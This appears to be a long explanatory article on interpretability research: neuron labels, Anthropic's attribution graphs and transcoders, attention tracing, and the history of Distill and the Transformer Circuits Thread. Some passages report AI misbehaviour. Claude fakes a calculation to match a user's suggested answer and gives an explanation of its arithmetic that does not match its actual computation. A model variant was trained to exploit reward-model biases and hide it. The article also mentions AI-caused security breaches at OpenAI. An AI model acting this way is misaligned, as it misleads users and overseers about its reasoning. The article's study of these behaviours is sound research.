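Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers can inspect them immediately and know that the model uses them. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained first, which takes a lot of computation, and it leaves out part of the model's activations.

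*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. An AI agent or a simple search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also lost to a trained probe in Google DeepMind's test, so neurons share this weakness. At steering a model's behaviour, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

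Neurons seem most useful when an investigator doesn't know what to look for. An auditor could compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to find hidden behaviours that retraining had added. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

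Facts are a harder case. In their first article, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related ideas, so a person could make sense of them, but nobody could find or remove a fact by looking for a single neuron.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. The practical results so far fit that judgement. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety, was harsher, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron's label describes what it responds to, but a model's behaviour depends on many thousands of neurons acting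 together.

testingthewaters proposes a simple standard for whether such labels are useful: an explanation should help someone predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. That is a demanding test for a neuron that detects Colorado in a passage about Colorado. It is more promising for neurons that reveal a hidden behaviour, which the prompt may give no sign of.

Neurons are also found only in the MLP layers. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes those layers in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream.

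## How does Anthropic trace a computation through Claude, and how much does the trace miss?

Knowing what each neuron or learned feature responds to isn't enough to explain how a model reaches an answer. Suppose features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals were all active just before Claude wrote "Austin". Claude might have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. To tell which, researchers need to know how the features are connected, just as the Clarity team needed the weights between curve detectors.

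Sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had used to find features, make those connections hard to calculate. They describe the activations on either side of an MLP layer, and researchers can't simply multiply weights through the layer's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder avoids this problem because researchers train it to predict the layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a long list. They can then calculate virtual weights between individual features, like those Anthropic had calculated between layers.

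Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. It builds on crosscoders, which Anthropic had introduced in October 2024 as a way to get consistent features across layers, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the team's publication feed. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders learn a new feature each time. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

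$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU works like ReLU but also sets small positive values to zero. Training minimizes the error in $\hat y^{\ell}$ across all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

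On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged those steps, and the average path through its diagram shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The team's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter Google model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

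### Building a graph for one prompt

The team replaces every MLP layer with the transcoder and calls the result a replacement model. It is a rough copy, because small errors in one layer affect the input to the next. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

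To study a prompt, the researchers correct this copy. They run the original model on the prompt, measure how far the transcoder's output is from the original's at every layer and token, and add the differences back as error terms. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns and the divisors from its normalization steps. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work alike.

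With all of this fixed, a feature's input is a simple sum. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route by which its output can reach the target, either directly through the stream or by way of attention heads. Consider a feature that raises the score of "Austin" as the next token, again with invented numbers. A Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, a feature for naming a capital has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and an error term contributes −0.2. The total is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is 3, and Texas accounts for most of it.

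An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, with arrows linking tokens, active features, error terms and possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the contributions, scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and store the results in a table $M$. The table $M$ gives influence in one step, $M^2$ gives influence in two steps, and so on, so the total is

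$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the answer, which usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. Finally, they group features with the same role by hand. In one prompt, for example, they grouped three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered was that the word starts with D.

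### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" excite others that lead Claude to name a capital. These two paths meet at features that raise the score of "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin. The graph therefore suggests that Claude takes both steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and uses a shortcut at the same time.

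The graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers set each group of features in Claude itself to a negative multiple of its usual activation. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened those for naming a capital and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital.

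The researchers then tested the Texas step by replacing it with California. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, produced a matching graph that ran through California to Sacramento. On the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so Claude must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

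Some of the other effects are weaker evidence than they look. Suppressing the Dallas features is almost guaranteed to reduce the Texas features, because the researchers calculate the arrow between them using the same weights that carry the effect. The change in Claude's answer is more informative because it also depends on later layers that the researchers did not alter. But setting features to zero often didn't change the output, so the researchers used negative values. The need for negative values suggests that the features capture only part of how Claude represents Texas.

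The circuit doesn't seem to be an artifact of the transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a method that works with the model's own neurons.

### Rhymes, sums and invented explanations

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, though they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" earlier in the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a word in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with it 70% of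 the time, usually adapting the rest of the line to fit. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

Claude uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if its estimate of the sum's size were still right but its last digit were wrong. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

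The feature that combines 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 here. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed Claude's prediction to 1998, so Claude uses the same feature for both tasks.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it learned to do arithmetic by a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it found the answer.

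On a harder problem, the mismatch between Claude's written working and its computation was more worrying. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, Claude got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, Claude's working always ended at the user's suggestion, but on a square root that it could calculate, it kept reaching the correct answer. This test doesn't depend on the transcoder and makes the reading of the graph much more convincing. But the team had a good idea of what it would find when it chose the problem, and an auditor might not.

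Claude used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Inserting synonym features from an English prompt made it give a synonym instead in all three languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a variant of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever their subject. When asked for a poem, this model often added a second one about writing poetry, which, according to its training data, reward models favor. Suppressing the related features cut the probability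 that it would begin this addition from about 48% to 12%.

### How much do the graphs leave out?

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained person can usually understand a finished graph's overall picture in one or two hours, though testing it may take longer. Anthropic estimates in its summary that the work takes a few hours per circuit for prompts of only tens of words, while a model's written reasoning on a difficult problem can run to thousands of words.

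Error terms hide part of the computation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% (zero would be perfect), compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Errors accumulate along a path, so tracing an answer back to the prompt is harder than explaining any single step. In one of the 18-layer model's better graphs, error terms supplied about 20% of the important inputs to its nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. Traces miss more when the text is unusual. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the team couldn't find what triggered the refusal.

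A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one may be crucial. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and they are active by default. Features for familiar names switch them off, so Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented "Michael Batkin". The researchers had to compare the two prompts to find this circuit, because the features that were switched off in the Jordan prompt did not appear in its graph. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

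Each graph describes one prompt, and combining several into a general account is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split the job among more specific features. Larger transcoders, which leave less unexplained, made this splitting worse.

A graph can reveal bad reasoning, as in the cosine problem, but because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

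### Does the replacement model compute as the original does?

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP layer's output perfectly on ordinary text and still compute it by a different method. For example, if a layer multiplied numbers with a general algorithm, a transcoder might instead memorize the most common products. The graph would then show a memorized table where the model uses an algorithm, and the difference would show only on numbers the transcoder hadn't seen.

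Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a case where their method can mislead in a similar way. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merges the repeated features, which makes the graph easier to read but removes this interaction from it. If the original model does rely on the interaction, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

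To measure the problem, the researchers took the graphs for 20 prompts, removed the features one at a time, and compared each removal's effect on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order. This is good support for using graphs to choose which features to test, although the experiment covered only a short range of layers after each feature.

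In a stricter test, the team changed a feature in both the corrected copy and the original model, then compared how their activations moved. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They became less alike with each further layer, in size even more than in direction. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but were, if anything, slightly less faithful. A graph is therefore more reliable for a step between nearby layers than for a long chain of steps. In the case studies, the team tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the strongest effect, so those experiments confirm the main steps but not the finer detail. In August 2025, Anthropic published *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note on how transcoders go wrong.

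### Why does an attention head take information from one token and not another?

The original graphs show what information attention heads moved between tokens, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. This makes the graphs nearly useless for some simple prompts. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the matching step that makes an induction head work, which the team had explained in its small models in 2021. Similarly, when Claude answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the "B" in the question but doesn't show how Claude identified B as the right option.

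Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. If each token's residual stream is a sum of features, the score that a head's QK part gives to two tokens is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i^T\,W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_m\sum_n a_m\,b_n\,\left(v_m^T\,W_{QK}\,v_n\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_m$ and $v_m$ are the activation and direction of a feature on the current token, and $b_n$ and $v_n$ are those of a feature on the earlier token. Researchers can sort the pairs by size and read the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph to find which heads to examine.

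The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To calculate each head's contribution, Kamath and colleagues therefore went back to sparse autoencoders, one for each layer's residual stream, so that every arrow crosses a single layer. However, this makes the steps through MLP layers nonlinear, and the team had originally used transcoders to keep those steps linear. The team had also tried replacing the attention layers with learned features, but this increased the errors.

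In the Aunt Sally prompt, an earlier group of heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and the heads that copied the name used that mark to find it. When the researchers prevented those heads from matching on the mark, Claude suggested generic names for an aunt instead. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and moving these features to another option shifted Claude's choice. But the trace couldn't show much of how Claude had marked the right option as correct, because that part of the computation was in the error terms.

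When Claude was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded if the colour and the fruit matched, and others if they clashed. Unexpectedly, Claude didn't seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads compared was enough to change Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

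However, a head can behave differently on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at heads across a broad range of documents. One of these heads had appeared in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the team's October 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line. That study found that Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve, rather than with a separate feature for each number. This complicates attribution graphs because a dictionary divides the curve into many features, so the graph shows many nodes for a single quantity.

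Luger and colleagues found that this line-length head also joins the pieces of long words and of years, such as "1" and "776". It joins the pieces of years strongly only from 1000 to 1986. They found this limit by testing years one by one, not from the feature pairs. The head for multiple-choice answers turned out to have a broader role, which seems to be finding whatever earlier content Claude is about to repeat, but the researchers couldn't define that role precisely enough to test it.

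Researchers outside Anthropic are also working on attention. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify the small sets of directions through which one part of a model causes a later attention head to select a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, an ICML 2026 paper, separates a head's comparisons into readable components, but still calls the lack of tools for explaining attention an open problem.

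### Graphs made outside Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a library for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. Participants in its fellowship programme led the work with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosts the graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later jointly published replications and extensions there. Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so work on open models is the main independent check on the method.

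Much of the outside work tries to reduce the hours each graph takes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five similar prompts with different content. The features' responses to these prompts help show what each feature does. *ADAG* groups the parts of a graph with a clustering algorithm and has a language model write the descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025 that no automatic grouping was good enough for all their case studies. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for the labelling.

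A feature's connections may be useful even without a complete graph. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. Researchers had usually chosen which features to change by looking at the text that activates them, but that text doesn't show what effects the features have.

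## Which people and working habits moved with the research?

*Feature Visualization* had three authors in 2017, *Zoom In* had six in 2020, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had more than two dozen in 2025. Chris Olah is the only person on all three lists, but the group's articles usually end with a statement of what each author did, and these statements show that the research was not Olah's alone.

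### Who did what at Google and OpenAI

The new search coordinates in *Feature Visualization* built on earlier work by Alexander Mordvintsev, who had found that evening out the frequencies in each update changed the pictures dramatically. Olah recognised that this was equivalent to searching in different coordinates, and the two then tried several ways of representing an image. Mordvintsev also introduced the diversity term, which Olah refined, and wrote the code for all the experiments. Ludwig Schubert helped them turn that code into the Lucid library and made an appendix with a picture for every neuron in InceptionV1. Olah drafted most of the text and the first versions of most of the interactive diagrams.

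Mordvintsev stayed at Google. Schubert and Shan Carter, the lead author of the activation atlases, left for OpenAI, and by March 2020 all six *Zoom In* authors worked there. They still credited Mordvintsev's early explorations for everything they had learned about InceptionV1.

Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh took this further and found the first "motif", a pattern of weights that recurs in different circuits. In this motif, negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons whose mechanism the team understood, and ran the detailed tests of curve detectors. Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. Carter, Schubert, Cammarata and Michael Petrov built the software that the research depended on. Olah advised the others throughout and wrote most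 of *Zoom In*, and Cammarata was deeply involved in framing it. In 2026 Cammarata, who had traced many of the original circuits, argued that the team had misread its evidence for superposition.

Some of the team's methods came from neuroscientists. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on why they weren't using tuning curves and on the importance of studying neurons in families. Both ideas became central to the work on curve detectors.

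Whether Olah founded the field depends on how one defines it. Pictures of what neurons detect go back at least to Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and *Feature Visualization* includes a chart of ten earlier works on the technique, some of them by Mordvintsev. *Zoom In* acknowledges that others had already suggested two of its three claims, that networks contain meaningful features and that different networks learn similar ones. It names no predecessor for the claim about circuits, although Lee and colleagues had described neurons by their strongest weights in 2008. The group's strongest claim to being first is for its attempt to explain a large network systematically from its weights, and the group's own statement credits four people with that research.

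### Who went to Anthropic and who did not

Anthropic's founding interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, has 25 authors, and Olah is the only one who also co-wrote *Zoom In*. Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson are listed first, as core research contributors. So a largely new group applied the approach to language models. Carter joined later and co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*.

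| Person | *Feature Visualization* (Google, 2017) | *Zoom In* (OpenAI, 2020) | *A Mathematical Framework* (Anthropic, 2021) | *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah | author | author | author | author |
| Schubert | author | author | – | – |
| Mordvintsev | author | – | – | – |
| Carter | thanked | author | – | author |
| Cammarata | – | author | – | – |
| Goh | – | author | – | – |
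| Petrov | – | author | – | – |
| Nanda | – | – | author | – |

Olah already knew some of his new colleagues, though. *Zoom In* thanks Amanda Askell, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who all later co-wrote the 2021 paper, and *Feature Visualization* had thanked Amodei in 2017.

Author lists are a rough guide to team size. Anthropic's include people who built shared software or led the company, so a paper with 25 authors doesn't necessarily have 25 interpretability researchers behind it. The numbers are firmer for the OpenAI period, when nine people contributed to the whole series of circuits articles.

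People later moved between rival organisations. Nanda left Anthropic and went on to lead the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that published the negative results on sparse autoencoders. Jan Leike, who coauthored OpenAI's 2023 work on explaining neurons automatically, joined Anthropic in 2024. Cammarata, who had started that work, went to Goodfire. Jacob Hilton, one of the harshest critics of Cammarata's 2026 essay, had written an article with Cammarata, Carter, Goh and Olah in 2020.

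Much of the criticism described in earlier sections therefore comes from people who had worked with the group. They know where the methods are weak, but they may also share some of the group's assumptions. So the tests by Borowski, Geirhos and their colleagues in Tübingen are valuable partly because those researchers came from outside.

### Goodfire, between Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of its founders, Tom McGrath, was at DeepMind when Olah and colleagues thanked him in 2020. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic, Olah's employer, among the investors. In February 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* reported that the company was worth $1.25 billion after the further round.

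Later in 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's staff were trying that summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about either an acquisition or a partnership. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's value in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way.

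The two companies reached a different agreement. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says Goodfire's researchers will work inside the company, mainly on "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Depending on the task, assessors can use internal resources such as saved versions of models, source code and training data. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings as the work goes on.

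Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. A comparison with Apollo supports his view. Apollo has said it will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's first job, by contrast, is to help a developer improve its models. That may well make the models safer, but it is less useful to someone who wants an independent judgement of them.

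### Research debt and the journal *Distill*

The group's style of publishing has lasted longer than most of its membership. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, give the reasoning behind it. Researchers accumulate this kind of debt when they publish results without properly explaining them, which leaves every reader to do the missing work. If $N$ researchers all want to follow one another, each has to write one explanation and understand almost $N$ others. The effort per person is roughly

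$$a + bN$$

where $a$ is the effort of explaining your own ideas and $b$ is the effort of understanding one other person's. More effort on explanation raises $a$ but lowers $b$, and the saving grows with the size of the field. Suppose that 20 extra hours on an article save each reader 15 minutes. With 80 readers the author's time just pays for itself, and with 1,000 readers it saves 250 hours. If nobody makes the effort, $bN$ eventually becomes too large, and people retreat into narrower specialities.

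Olah and Carter also argue that a good explanation often transforms an idea instead of just polishing it, so explaining an idea can take as much skill as discovering it. Yet people who want to do this work have no career path because their colleagues don't regard it as real research.

*Distill* was an attempt to change that by publishing such work in a scientific journal. Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research founded it in March 2017, according to the encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)*. Carter and Olah were editors-in-chief, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who had written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with Olah, joined them in 2018. Many articles had interactive diagrams.

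The journal's best evidence that explanation can produce research is an article Goh wrote before the Clarity team existed. It explained momentum, a technique that speeds up model training. Distill (2018) reports that Goh found gaps in the explanation while building an interactive diagram of the mathematics, and made the surprising discovery that momentum evens out the rates at which different parts of a problem improve. This one case fits the argument of *Research Debt*, but it doesn't show that interactive diagrams usually lead to discoveries.

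Distill also borrowed methods from software engineering. Each article had a public folder on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where reviewers and authors argued and readers could follow changes, correct mistakes and question the authors after publication. Some diagrams came with notebooks, web pages where readers could run or change code without installing anything. The editors called this "active reproducibility" because it made experiments easy to repeat, rather than merely possible to repeat. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who viewed articles with notebooks.

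The journal was still small, with 12 papers published by then and an average of 23 citations each. That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, though Distill called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential papers.

The same few people were often authors, editors and friends. When *Feature Visualization* went through review, Ian Goodfellow of the journal's steering committee had to take over as editor, and the journal published the article's three anonymous reviews. This was a reasonable safeguard, but it didn't remove the appearance of a conflict of interest. According to *Distill (journal)*, The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, called the journal's launch overhyped and pointed out that most of the authors worked for Google.

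### Why *Distill* stopped

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might be extended indefinitely. The statement, which Olah and Cammarata drafted with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam, gives burnout as one reason. The editors were volunteers with other jobs, and on some early articles they had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and the writing. They were also in the awkward position of coaching an author for weeks and then having to decide whether to reject the article. If the help amounted to coauthorship, accepting credit for it created a conflict of interest.

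The editors had also stopped believing in their original plan, which was to use the status of a journal to win respect for unusual articles. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in *Distill* didn't persuade conservative ones. The main obstacles for authors were the amount of work and the rare mix of scientific and design skills that such articles required, and a journal could do little about either.

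Distill recommended that most researchers self-publish their work after asking colleagues for criticism. The editors argued that formal reviewers often have little time and little at stake, whereas colleagues want to help someone they know. They also doubted that ordinary peer review catches many errors, and preferred to concentrate review on important or controversial papers. They based these views mostly on their experience as editors, not on measurements. But a colleague who wants to help an author isn't necessarily the person most likely to find a serious mistake, and this weakness in the argument matters for Anthropic's later papers.

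### From one Circuits thread to another

In the journal's 2018 update, Distill's editors worried that its high standards encouraged authors to hold back results until they were mature. The thread format grew out of this concern, and the Circuits thread, which *Zoom In* opened in 2020, was an experiment in publishing more quickly. It collected short articles, presented as exploratory, on single circuits or small families of neurons. Anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel, where the organisers also suggested small projects to newcomers. Earlier authors decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

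The thread was meant to mix articles with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, but none of its nine articles was a separate critical commentary. Outsiders still influenced the work informally. Olah and colleagues thank three participants in the Slack channel by name, and say that neuroscientists had taught them about weaknesses in their methods.

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread began in December 2021, five months after *Distill* went on hiatus. Its articles look like *Distill* articles because they use the page template that *Distill* had released for anyone to use. They also keep *Distill*'s interactive diagrams and statements of who did what.

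| | Circuits thread | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | *Distill*, a journal | Anthropic |
| Outside participation | Open Slack channel and submissions | Comments and replications by invitation |
| Early results | Short articles | Informal updates |
| Disputed articles | An uninvolved editor decides | No outside editor |
| Main subject | InceptionV1, which anyone can download | Small research models and Claude |

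Inviting comments has worked better at Anthropic in at least one respect. Anthropic published its 2022 paper on induction heads with outside replications by Scherlis and Lieberum. Scherlis's results left part of the effect unexplained, so the replications did more than endorse the paper. The informal updates also address the old worry about unfinished results, since Anthropic can release a preliminary note without turning it into a full paper.

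Anthropic's thread lacks neutral ground. Distill had counted this among a journal's real benefits, because people from several institutions may feel less comfortable publishing together on the website of one of them. It proposed giving each article a separate website, but Anthropic publishes the thread under its own name. The authors also choose whom to invite and decide when an article is ready. Anthropic's papers report many of their own failures, but no outsider has the authority to require another experiment before publication.

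### Striking examples or measurements?

Most people who remember this research remember a few examples, such as the neuron that responded to both cats and cars or the version of Claude that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interactive articles present such examples well, but they can also make them more convincing than the evidence warrants, because readers exploring a well-chosen diagram don't see the neurons the authors left out.

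Readers responded strongly to Cammarata's 2026 essay, which was written in this style. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Goodfire did not publish its systematic tests of neurons in a language model until the following month.

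Olah and others have long defended qualitative work by comparing it to natural science. In a post recommending *Zoom In*, an article by Olah and colleagues, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's view that machine learning should seek understanding first, as the natural sciences do. Hubinger thought the article offered concrete, testable claims that people might build a field on.

Olah and colleagues drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished sciences that have agreed on their problems and methods from those that have not. They placed interpretability in the second group and quoted Goodfellow's remark that "I don't think we even have the right definitions." If that is right, an early benchmark could reward researchers for measuring the wrong thing. Whole networks are also too complicated for many reliable general statements, so the team made exact statements about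 small circuits. They accepted that this narrowed what they could say, and hoped that researchers could eventually break statements about a model's whole behaviour down into statements about circuits.

Two examples from InceptionV1 show where the defence of qualitative evidence holds and where it fails. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, from synthetic pictures to hand-written weights, and add that none of these methods is specific to curves. For neuron 55, which responds to cats and cars, they relied on a synthetic picture. The problem in this case was that the team didn't use most of its good tests on the neuron that became its standard example, not that the evidence was qualitative.

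This also means that asking for numbers in general would only partly help, since automated scores and tests with human participants have had flaws too. Numbers are most useful when they measure how often an explanation works, as Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of their success rate does. Without that figure, a reader of their case studies could easily have assumed that the method nearly always works.

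### What can outsiders still check?

InceptionV1 was unusually well suited to open research. Anyone could download it, and *Feature Visualization* came with the Lucid code and pictures of every neuron. OpenAI Microscope later added photographs. Anyone who doubted a claim about neuron 55 could look up that neuron and run their own tests.

Borowski's team, Geirhos's team and Gorton all ran new experiments on the same network. The model was public, so Cammarata could revisit the cat and car neuron after leaving OpenAI for another employer. This openness made the correction possible, although it took six years.

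Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can type in the Dallas prompt and see whether Claude answers "Austin", but they can't suppress the Texas features or look for connections the researchers missed. They can run some experiments using only the model's replies, such as varying the suggested answer to the cosine problem, but they would need the weights to reproduce most of the evidence about circuits.

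Those weights are Anthropic's main product and could help people misuse the model, so it has reasons unrelated to interpretability to keep them private. It has compensated in part by releasing the library for attribution graphs, which others have used on open models. This lets outsiders test whether the method works in general. But replicating a result in another model, as Arora and colleagues did with the Dallas circuit in Llama, can't show whether Anthropic interpreted Claude correctly, because two models may reach the same answer in different ways.

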